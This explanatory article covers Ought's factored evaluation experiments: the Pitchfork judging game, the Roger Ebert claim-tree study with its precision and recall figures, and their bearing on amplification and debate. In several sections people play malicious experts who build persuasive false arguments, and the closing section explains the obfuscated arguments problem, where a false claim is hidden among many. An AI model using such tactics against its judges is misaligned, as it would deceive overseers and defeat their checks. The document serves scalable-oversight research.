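# Ought's factored evaluation experiments: judging arguments one step at a time

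## The idea under test and the question game of 2019

People often have to rely on experts whose work they cannot fully check. Most patients, for example, have not read the studies behind their surgeon's advice. AI safety researchers study a version of this problem in which the expert is an AI system. Developers train these systems partly by grading their answers, and a grader who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise work that is too long or too hard for them to check directly.

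One proposal is to split the checking among many people, each of whom sees only a small part of the material. In 2019 Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried this on reading comprehension. Some participants read a whole text and answered questions about it. Others saw a few hundred characters at most and had to work out which answers were true. Owain Evans, who sat on Ought's board and worked on the research, described these as experiments with human participants and no machine learning. They were meant to test whether certain proposals for training AI systems could work at all.

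### Splitting up the thinking

In a June 2019 talk, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained the difficulty using the question of whether someone who wears glasses should get laser eye surgery. In his example, plenty of experts could answer, but they care only about the score the asker gives them. The asker cannot easily grade them on results, which may be years away and hard to interpret. Grading them on their reasoning is no easier, since they know more than the asker. Ought (2019) wrote in a summary of the talk that developers at the time knew how to train machine learning systems only where they had clear metrics or could easily give feedback.

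The asker can grade answers to smaller questions. For example, anyone can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts on eye surgery and check which factors they discuss. Stuhlmüller hoped to start from questions like that and build up to the large one step by step.

Ought used the term *factored cognition* for doing a complex mental task by splitting it into small pieces, each handled, in the words of its mid-2018 update, by "individual agents who don't know the big picture". In the version Ought presented that spring, a participant opens a workspace containing one question. The participant can take notes, reply, or ask subquestions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Nobody spends more than about 15 minutes on a workspace, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. This isolation stops any one person from gradually coming to understand the whole problem and solving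 it in the ordinary way. Stuhlmüller later added that factored cognition is a research question (can people break up complex thinking like this, and how?) and is not by itself a method for making AI systems safe.

The idea comes in two forms, and Ought illustrated both with a small grammar exercise in its October 2019 progress update. *Factored generation* uses the pieces to produce an answer. A participant sees a sentence and the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?", then returns a list. *Factored evaluation* uses the pieces to judge someone else's answer. The participant sees two candidate answers to the same question and picks the better one.

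### Two proposals with the same foundation

Two well-known proposals for training AI systems depend on something like this being true. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed one of them, *iterated amplification*, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person receives a hard question, thinks of subquestions, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and assembles an answer from the subanswers. The developers then train the AI to predict the answers this team produces. That makes the AI slightly better, which makes the team slightly better in the next round. The person never has to read everything. For example, a question about a hundred-page design document might break down into questions about single paragraphs.

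Christiano and colleagues showed that the training loop works on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. But a hand-written program broke up the questions in place of a person, and they said their results had no bearing on whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

The other proposal is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a less informed human judge picks the winner. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues noted that amplification relies on a similar assumption, that a lie is harder to keep up than to expose through a person's questions. Both proposals require people who see only a small part of a problem to judge that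 part correctly, and require many such judgments to combine into a correct judgment of the whole.

Ought's version is stricter than debate in one respect: it hands each part to a different person. A debate judge usually looks at the entire exchange before deciding, as Ought (2020) pointed out when it reported its later experiment on movie reviews. Irving and colleagues had considered something close to Ought's version, a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. They conceded that such a judge might be weaker or more prone to error, and wrote that whether people are good enough at judging this way was an empirical question.

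Researchers could also investigate this question without a powerful AI. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They proposed experiments in which people play the parts of the AI systems, and they cited Ought's project as similar earlier work. Language models of the period could not have filled those roles. Ought built a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, that split factual questions into parts and looked up each part on Google. It answered about 30% of a standard question set correctly.

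Ought was new when it began this work. Stuhlmüller had been a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, and the organisation's stated mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, which explains the funder's $525,000 grant of May 2018. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the amplification and the debate papers, also gave money and sat on Ought's board. The people testing the assumption therefore had close ties to the people whose proposals depended on it. That is no reason to distrust the results, and Ought was quite frank about how little it had shown.

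### From producing answers to judging them

Ought began with factored generation. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar places. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Most sessions gave each person 90 seconds per workspace. Ought reported that questions which take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split among participants, so the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, and Ought began to favour limiting how much text each participant could read and write, rather than how much time they had.

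In a looser experiment, each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. Ought could not say how much of that failure came from splitting up the work, because some participants would not have solved the puzzles alone either. At the end of 2018, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

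In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, for four reasons.

1. Where experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use those answers as they are. The same goes for AI systems that learn a task whole, provided someone can evaluate what comes out.
2. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Ought's example was a Sudoku.
3. Generating an answer to anything interesting took an enormous tree of subquestions. Ought could shrink a tree by letting an "oracle", a participant who has all the background information, answer the dull branches directly. It could also let an adversary choose which branches to expand, by hunting for a place where the splitting fails. By then the experiment is already close to factored evaluation.
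4. Demonstrations alone are not enough to train a system that cannot copy them exactly. Its answers will deviate somehow, and the demonstration does not settle which deviations are harmless. Evaluation supplies a score, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) can use directly.

Stuhlmüller described the change in terms of the fourth reason, as a move from amplification with imitation to amplification with reinforcement learning. Ought set generation aside only temporarily, and expected working systems to use both generation and evaluation.

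The second reason is the one people tend to repeat, and I think it is weaker than it looks.

Sudoku solutions are especially easy to check. A finished grid has 27 rows, columns and boxes, and the checker only has to confirm that each contains the digits one to nine, so a wrong grid always fails. Irving and colleagues drew the same contrast from computer science, between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly. But they added that many questions are harder than either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to notice.

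Open-ended questions tend to be of this harder kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that 19th-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. They add that training an AI on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Splitting a hard task into easier ones, the idea Ought was testing, is still among their leading candidates for a remedy, but they doubt that existing schemes can properly combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

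Even the noun exercise is not clear-cut. If two lists differ by one word, the judge only has to decide about that word, which is easy. But to confirm that a list is complete, the judge has to search the sentence for nouns, which is the original task. Comparing answers takes less work than certifying them, but it only shows that one answer is better than the other, and both may be wrong. The argument about reward signals is stronger, because a developer who wants to use reinforcement learning needs a score whether or not the scoring is easy.

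### The Pitchfork game

Ought's main experiment for much of 2019 was a game in which a judge chose between two answers to a root question, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. The question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music website, thought of an album. Both experts could read the whole review. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding, but could read at most 650 characters in total, too few to cover the review.

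Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions in his talk. The honest expert was to read the text and answer as accurately and helpfully as possible. The malicious expert was to write a plausible answer that would be clearly wrong to anyone who had read the full text, and won if the judge accepted it. Neither could misquote the text or misstate where a quote came from. Anything else they wrote might be a lie, so the judge could rely only on the quotes.

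Each of those six questions started a new game, because the judge could not simply trust the replies. Both experts answered the question, and a different judge picked the better answer. That judge could also ask questions, each of which started another game. The process ended only when a judge chose an answer without asking anything more.

Stuhlmüller demonstrated a round using a Wikipedia article instead of an album review. The article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The root question was whether the plan could have worked. One expert answered that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of the project.

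The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other, and is told that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a pykrete boat is possible. Another judge has to decide how strong that argument is. One reply is that it is strong, and the other is that certain claims refute it. This judge asks whether the claims would refute the argument if they were true, and then whether they are true. The dispute is now only about whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that the boat would work at full scale. Each expert offers a quote from the article. One quote is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other is about the team building a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way.

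None of the judges has read the article, but even one who knows nothing about pykrete can see which quote answers the question. That settles the claim about scale, which undercuts the argument from *MythBusters* and gives the judge at the top good reason to reject the answer that blamed the commanders.

This is a neat demonstration, but only a demonstration. Stuhlmüller picked the example and the questions to show the mechanism. He told his audience that Ought still wanted to understand what sorts of questions the mechanism reliably works for, "if any".

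### What Ought learned from play

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Ought had expected them to develop good questioning strategies on their own if they knew the rules and were told whether they won. That mostly didn't happen. Participants did find tactics, but many of these suited the particular rules and the Pitchfork reviews, and Ought wanted strategies that would carry over to other material. Its own staff also found such strategies hard to invent. Ought concluded that the problem needed sustained attention from a few people, and that a background in probability and logic helped.

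One strategy had the judge break each answer into separate claims and demand evidence for each. Another asked the experts to state how likely each answer was to be the better one and which parts of it were likely to mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always start by asking what procedure to use for deciding, and then follow it. Saunders also proposed asking each expert for a complete argument up front, laid out in levels in a standard format, for the judges to check. Ought thought none of these was enough on its own. The last one looks a lot like the design Ought used next.

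Ordinary human error was another problem. Even skilled participants would sooner or later misread a question or click on the wrong answer, and in a tree of linked judgments, one mistake near the bottom can let the malicious expert win. Suppose every judge is right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all the judgments it depends on are right. With six judgments, the final answer is right about 74% of the time, and with 42, about 12%.

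Ought's planned remedy was *ensembling*, which meant giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. Using three voters per judgment triples the judging work and raises the 12% in this example to about 74%. The 74% assumes that the voters err independently. Voting corrects careless clicks, but it does much less against a well-made deception that fools most people who see it, and the malicious expert's job was to produce such deceptions.

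Extra work was a problem because the trees were already too big. A judge who uses all six questions starts six new games, whose judges can start 36 more, and another layer can add 216. The most extreme tree Ought reported ran for over two months without answering its root question. By then it included 42 subquestions and 195 assignments across 22 participants. Large trees had been one of Ought's reasons for abandoning factored generation, and Ought acknowledged that factored evaluation produced them too. An unfinished tree also provides almost no evidence, because it doesn't show whether the judge at the top would have picked the honest answer.

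Ought's fix was a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree to explore and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. The amount of work then grows with the depth of the tree rather than its full breadth. Debate uses the same shortcut. Irving and colleagues argued that one line of argument can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, provided that strong players choose it. That is a demanding condition for part-time contractors, since an honest expert who fails to spot the branch where the lie is weakest may concede the point that would have exposed it.

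Ought's October update doesn't include a figure for how often judges chose the honest answer. Ought concluded there that "we haven't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably" on these reading tasks. Stuhlmüller had explained earlier in the year that the experiments were mainly meant to get feedback on the set-up, which kept changing from week to week, and that scaling up any one version would have been a mistake.

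For the next stage, Ought planned to have its staff devise the strategies instead of leaving players to discover them. Participants would carry out these strategies under tighter conditions, starting with single-layer trees and adding depth only once each layer worked reliably. Ought also set up a review board of ten academics to advise on experimental design. This more cautious plan led to the movie-review experiment, which produced Ought's first quantitative results.

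## The claim-tree experiment and its results

In its next experiment, Ought replaced the judges' questions with arguments fixed in advance. Its staff wrote a complete case for a claim about a movie review, and each participant judged one piece of it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five co-authors.

### How the experiment worked

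Each trial began with a random review by Roger Ebert, the American film critic. An expert read the whole review and wrote a *root claim* about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The experiment treated this one reader's judgment as the correct answer.

The expert then built a *claim tree*, which sets out the case for the root claim in levels. If the root claim was false, the expert still had to support it, much like the malicious expert in the earlier game. The *depth* of a tree is the number of levels of support under the root claim, and Ought made three versions of every tree:

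- Depth 0 is the bare root claim.
- Depth 1 adds quotes from the review that support the root claim.
- Depth 2 puts subclaims under the root claim, and quotes under each subclaim.

A second expert, who had also read the whole review, added *rebuttals* to the trees with evidence. These were quotes meant to undermine part of the argument, for example by showing that a supporting quote meant something different in context. The second expert could only quote the review and could not explain why a quote mattered.

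Each link in a tree is a *step*. A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps, three from quotes to a subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root claim. A judge saw one step, without the rest of the tree or the review. Judges of a subclaim read its quotes and the rebuttals, then said how likely the subclaim was to be true. Judges of the top step read the subclaims and rebuttals, then had to say how likely the root claim was, assuming every subclaim was true. Every judge gave a *credence* from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

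The assumption about subclaims allows Ought to divide the work. The judge at the top doesn't need to know whether the subclaims are true, because other people check that. If the subclaims are all true and together they establish the root claim, then the root claim is true. So a tree for a false root claim must have a bad step somewhere, and the method works if the judges of that step notice.

A debate judge, by contrast, sees the whole exchange. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue about where someone should go on vacation. One recommends Bali, the other objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In a claim tree, the first expert can't answer objections because there is only one round of rebuttals, and no judge sees how the steps fit together.

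Judges also had a harder task in the new design than in the Pitchfork game, because they had to say how good a single argument was instead of comparing two answers.

Ought had a small pool of participants, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree and could have carried over what they had read. To limit this, Ought avoided assigning anyone to the same tree more than once where it could, asked participants whether they had relevant knowledge from other steps, and threw out their judgments if they did. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of the same tree.

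### Turning credences into a verdict

At least four people judged each step that Ought analysed. Ought combined their credences by taking a percentile, and counted the step as valid if the result was above a threshold.

Ought's example uses four credences: 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along this list. There are three gaps between the four numbers, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the 25th percentile is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, or 17.5%. With a threshold of 50%, this step fails. The numerical software library NumPy uses the same percentile formula by default. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 0th is the lowest credence.

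Ought then applied the *weakest-link rule*, accepting the root claim only if every step was valid. Here is an invented tree with three subclaims, evaluated using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold.

| Step | Credences (%) | 25th percentile | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes to subclaim A | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Quotes to subclaim B | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 70 | Yes |
| Quotes to subclaim C | 20, 40, 75, 85 | 35 | No |
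| Subclaims to root claim | 65, 70, 85, 90 | 68.75 | Yes |

Subclaim C fails, so the procedure rejects the root claim, even though the other three steps look fine. The average credence for subclaim C is 55%, so a procedure that used averages instead of a percentile would have accepted the whole tree.

Under the weakest-link rule, one misjudged step is enough to make a sound argument fail. But the rule is lenient about small doubts, because it doesn't add them up across steps. A tree whose four steps each get a combined credence of 60% passes a 50% threshold, even though the chance that all four steps hold is only 13% if the doubts are independent.

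### Why Ought cared most about false positives

The procedure could err by accepting a false root claim (a *false positive*) or rejecting a true one (a *false negative*). *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

Ought put precision first and tried to raise recall only once precision was high. Its report on the experiment gives no reason for this, but Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) comes close to giving one. Ought hoped that people would eventually use such systems in high-stakes situations, and it wanted to ensure that a malicious expert never won because of an avoidable mistake. A false positive is such a win and can lead someone to act on a lie, while a false negative only wastes a good answer.

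High precision is easy to get if recall doesn't matter, since a procedure that accepts one very safe claim and rejects everything else can score 100%. Precision also depends on what share of the claims are true, which was about half in Ought's data. A procedure that accepts 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones, which is roughly the best result Ought reported, has a precision of about 91% on that mix. If only one claim in ten were true, the same procedure would have a precision of about 54%.

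### The results

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The participants made 2,722 judgments:

- 826 judgments of the bare claims at depth 0
- 344 judgments at depth 1, where each tree has one step
- 1,552 judgments at depth 2, where the 49 trees have 207 steps in total, or about four each

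Ought included the bare claims to check whether participants could guess the answers, and they couldn't. The median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. That is below half, but pure guessing would produce a result at least that far from half, in either direction, about one time in six.

For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. These were the best results:

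| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Ought wrote that it had restricted the analysis to 49 trees. The counts for depth 2 add up to 49, but those for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. The columns therefore don't cover quite the same claims, though this makes little difference to the percentages.

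An accuracy of 0.69 is better than chance, but not by a lot, since rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The precision figures also depend on very few trees, because the procedure accepted only 11 claims at each of depths 1 and 2. A standard 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 59% to nearly 100% if ten of the 11 are right, and from 48% to 98% if nine are. Neither interval accounts for Ought picking the settings that made the results look best.

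### What happens at other settings

Ought acknowledged how much these numbers depend on the percentile and threshold. The table lists the best setting for depth 2, followed by three others that Ought reported. The counts in the third and fourth columns are calculated from Ought's percentages.

| Percentile | Threshold | True accepted (of 24) | False accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
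|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

A natural setting to try is the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold. A step then passes if roughly three-quarters of its judges think it more likely valid than not. At that setting, two in five accepted claims are false. (The percentages imply eight false positives, but Ought counted nine when it reviewed the errors individually.) Ought mapped all the possible settings and found that only a few gave high precision and accuracy.

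The best setting used the 1st percentile of the judges' credences, which is a strange choice. With seven judges, that percentile lies just 6% of the way from the lowest credence to the second lowest, so the harshest judge in effect decides the step. Under the weakest-link rule, the harshest judge of any step then decides the whole tree. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and one credence much below 23% was enough to make it fail.

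In the invented tree above, subclaim C fails at this setting because one judge gave it 20%. If that judge had given it 25%, the procedure would have accepted the root claim.

This defeats much of the purpose of ensembling, since at the 1st percentile a single careless low credence can decide the outcome. The verdict also depends on the number of judgments. Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of giving a very low credence by mistake. A sound tree has a 44% chance of avoiding any such mistake with 16 judgments, but only a 19% chance with 32. Ought didn't hold the number of judgments per step constant, so some trees had more chances than others to be rejected by a single low credence.

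### Why the harshest judge was so useful

How people judged helps explain the strange setting. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but judges disagreed widely about the same step even when they had the same evidence. They gave higher credences to true claims than to false ones, but leaned towards "true" in general. For most steps the average credence was above 50%, even where the expert had written the claim to be false.

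Some lean of this kind is expected, since an expert had picked the supporting quotes to make each claim look true. This lean makes averaging work badly, and Ought noted that using the mean would have produced more false positives.

Judges agreed strongly that some of the true claims were true, but Ought found no false claims on which they agreed in the same way. Strong doubt from at least one person was therefore a good sign that something was wrong with a step, and a very low percentile picks up that doubt. It also rejects many sound arguments, because 14 of the 24 true claims had a doubter too.

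The same pattern shows up with a less extreme percentile, the 25th. Nine of the trees for false claims then had a step with a combined credence below 25%, compared with only one of the trees for true claims. If Ought had rejected just those ten trees, it would have kept 23 of the 24 true claims but also accepted 16 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.65 and a precision of 0.59. The judges were fairly good at exposing some bad arguments but much worse at confirming good ones, which high precision requires.

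### Choosing the settings after seeing the data

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after collecting the judgments. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed so much that Ought didn't find the comparison helpful. Fitting settings to a data set and then measuring performance on the same data makes a method look better than it is, because the settings also fit chance patterns in that data.

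Medical researchers have measured this effect for diagnostic tests, which need a cutoff score for a positive result. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated tests that correctly identify 84% of sick people and 84% of healthy people. When they chose the best cutoff from a sample of 40, both figures appeared to be about 90%. With a sample of 200, both appeared to be about 86%.

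The same thing happens with real data. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled the results of 44,503 people and drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people. The best cutoff in the full data was a score of 8, but in the samples it ranged from 2 to 21. Fitting the cutoff to each sample overstated the test's sensitivity (recall) by 6.4 percentage points on average. Using a cutoff of 8 every time removed nearly all the bias.

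These figures don't apply directly to Ought's experiment, because the medical studies fitted one number and weighed both kinds of error equally, while Ought fitted two numbers and put precision first. But Ought had only 49 trees, and its best settings jumped from the 72nd percentile to the 30th to the 1st as depth increased, as one would expect if noise strongly influenced the choice of settings.

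Depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much precision fitting alone can produce. Judges at this depth had no evidence, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision, by accepting two claims that both happened to be true. Two claims picked at random from the 51 would both be true almost a quarter of the time, so high precision is weak evidence that the procedure works when it accepts so few claims.

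On the other hand, the same search reached a recall of only 0.08 when judges saw just the bare claims, against 0.36 and 0.42 when they had evidence. If Ought had fixed the depth-2 setting in advance, a result at least as good as ten true claims and one false one would occur by chance about once in 570 tries. The search makes a chance result more likely than that, though probably not likely enough to explain the whole result. The judges did seem to learn something from single steps, but it is hard to say how much without new trees judged at settings chosen beforehand.

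### Did the second level help?

Ought wanted performance to improve as trees got deeper, because factored cognition can only handle large problems if bigger trees do better than small ones. If a second level of support didn't improve performance, that would be a bad sign, at least on this task.

The best depth-2 result is slightly ahead of the best depth-1 result on every measure, but counted in trees, the lead is one more true claim accepted and one fewer false claim accepted. The settings were also fitted separately for the two results. Ought wrote that its results "don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly".

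The setup also favored depth 2. Its top-level judges could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges got 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording, so the real gap was smaller, but any gap makes it harder to attribute an improvement to the extra level. The experts had also been told to write claims that suited depth-2 trees best. Even with these advantages and four and a half times as many judgments, depth 2 did about as well as depth 1. Ought suggested that the two depths may be too similar, and that a difference might appear only with deeper trees.

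## Why judges accepted false claims and rejected true ones

Ought also reviewed the depth-2 trees that its procedure got wrong and noted what had caused each error. It used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, which gave many more false positives than the single one at its best-scoring setting. Its list has 12 false negatives and nine false positives, and many trees appear under more than one cause.

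### False claims that got through

| What went wrong | Trees (of 9) | Ought's proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges missed that key evidence was absent | 8 | Let rebuttals make claims; instruct and train judges better |
| Steps were too complex | 8 | Give judges practice and feedback; use simpler steps in larger trees |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebuttals make claims; train participants on figurative language |
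| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 | Have several people review a root claim before anyone builds its tree |
| Rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Check the quality of rebuttals |

Ought had tried none of these remedies and wrote that it couldn't be confident they would work. The two most common causes occur together in seven trees, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. In three of the nine trees, the root claim may not have been false, in which case the expert's answer key was partly at fault.

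One false claim, in Ought's simplified wording, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, one describing the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other calling the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Details scattered through the review, such as one activist being a college graduate, make this clear, but Ought found them hard to condense into a short quote.

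Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the short quote that supports it, and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Someone who sees only the quote should think the claim is probably true, with odds better than 3 to 2 in favor, and someone who reads the whole review should think it is almost certainly false, with odds of more than 9 to 1 against. The rest of the review therefore has to shift the odds against the claim by a factor of at least 13.5, and the second expert had 200 characters to convey that evidence. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

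Better judges wouldn't solve this, because a judge who sees the quote without the context and answers 60% has read the evidence correctly, and that answer is still above the threshold.

The other example that Ought worked through is a failure of judgment. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad a movie's political statement had reached a global audience even though China had banned the movie. It had four subclaims:

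1. The reviewer emphasizes the movie's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the movie is spreading despite the ban.

The judges of the top step had to assume that all four claims were true. Three are about politics and one is about excitement, but none connects the two. The reviewer was actually excited by the movie's artistic take on history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because no quote from a review can show that an argument has left something out.

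Splitting up the argument was supposed to expose this kind of error, but here the judges saw the bad step and accepted it. Ought concluded that many of the steps were still too complex. Judges had to weigh evidence against rebuttals and consider fine points of wording, much like the work factored evaluation was meant to break up.

Letting the second expert write explanations would help in both examples. "The reviewer is describing adults, one of whom has finished college" is well under 200 characters. But an explanation, unlike a quote, can be a lie, so a dishonest second expert could get a true claim rejected by inventing an objection. Ought's version accounts for this by giving each rebuttal its own supporting quotes and its own rebuttal, which makes the trees larger.

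### True claims that failed

| What went wrong | Trees (of 12) | Ought's proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the root claim was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Use deeper trees |
| The truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 | Have more people review root claims |
| The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 | Have more people review trees |
| A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Have more people review trees |
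| Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Have more people review trees |

Ought classed the last three causes as mistakes by the experts who built the trees. These mistakes contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives. An overly specific subclaim, for instance, can lead judges to reject a whole tree because the quotes don't support a detail that the root claim doesn't need.

Indirect evidence is a more basic problem. One review describes a film in which Ruth, a decent woman, suffers a series of small cruelties. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a pickup truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is positive, so an expert who wants to show that the reviewer liked the film has nothing short to quote.

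Ought's own list only modestly supports its expectation that deeper trees would help with cases like this. Of the six trees with indirect evidence, only one has no other cause listed. The other five also had an ambiguous root claim or a mistake by the expert, so more careful review might have fixed some of them without extra depth.

### How far the findings generalize

Ought did not believe its results applied to a broad range of claims. Its employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the trees. They chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims also stayed close to the text, because small trees can't support long chains of inference. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree despite Ought's precautions, and Ought adjusted the judges' instructions slightly while collecting data.

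It's unclear whether these problems make the judges look better or worse than they are. Ought raised the possibility that untrained experts are worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the judges look better. Badly built trees for true claims would make them look worse. Ought was somewhat reassured by its mixed results, which suggested that it hadn't happened to choose a narrow set of convenient claims. But if the claims were convenient after all, the mixed results suggest that judges would do worse on harder ones.

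Ought also suspected that judges disagreed so much partly because the task was unclear to them. It suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### Would larger trees help?

Several of Ought's remedies make trees larger. Ought thought that a depth-5 tree should work reliably for more claims than a depth-2 tree, and it wanted to eventually evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

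But mistakes add up in larger trees, as they did in the Pitchfork game. To illustrate with numbers that are not Ought's, suppose every step in a tree is sound and judges pass each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A tree with n steps then passes with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Steps in the tree | Trees that pass at 90% per step | Reliability per step needed to pass 90% of trees |
|---|---|---|
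| 4 | 66% | 97.4% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 121 | 0.0003% | 99.9% |

The last row is for a depth-5 tree in which every claim above the lowest level has three subclaims. Ought's procedure did a little worse than 90% per step. At the setting Ought used for its error analysis, half of the true claims passed, which corresponds to about 85% per step given an average of 4.2 steps per tree.

Real failures would probably cluster in badly built trees, so judges would reject somewhat fewer true claims than if each step failed independently. Simpler steps should also be easier to judge. But larger trees help only if the failure rate per step falls about as fast as the number of steps grows. Going from four steps to 20 without losing more true claims requires cutting that rate from 10% to about 2%.

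A larger tree would also reject more false claims, but not necessarily because judges found the flaws. If judges pass flawed steps as readily as sound ones, 88% of 20-step trees fail whether the claim is true or false, so a rejection is no evidence that the claim is false.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In Ought's examples, an expert who had read the review could find the flaw even if a judge could not. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes arguments whose flaws the experts can't find either. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges, who had to pass a reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong to qualify. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution to it.

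A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. The simplest example uses a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of numbers like this. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which.

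Barnes and Christiano also used formal logic to show how a debater could defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, because "if A, then F" is false when A is true and counts as true when A is false. Anyone who is unsure about A can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can defend each claim in the same way using a new statement, so every round doubles the number of claims while only one of them remains false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and someone who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

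The judge can't just side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Honest arguments about the physics problems were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two partly written ones, each already with around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was over whether something was almost 100% or 96% certain. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side, and Ought's judges were much less precise than that.

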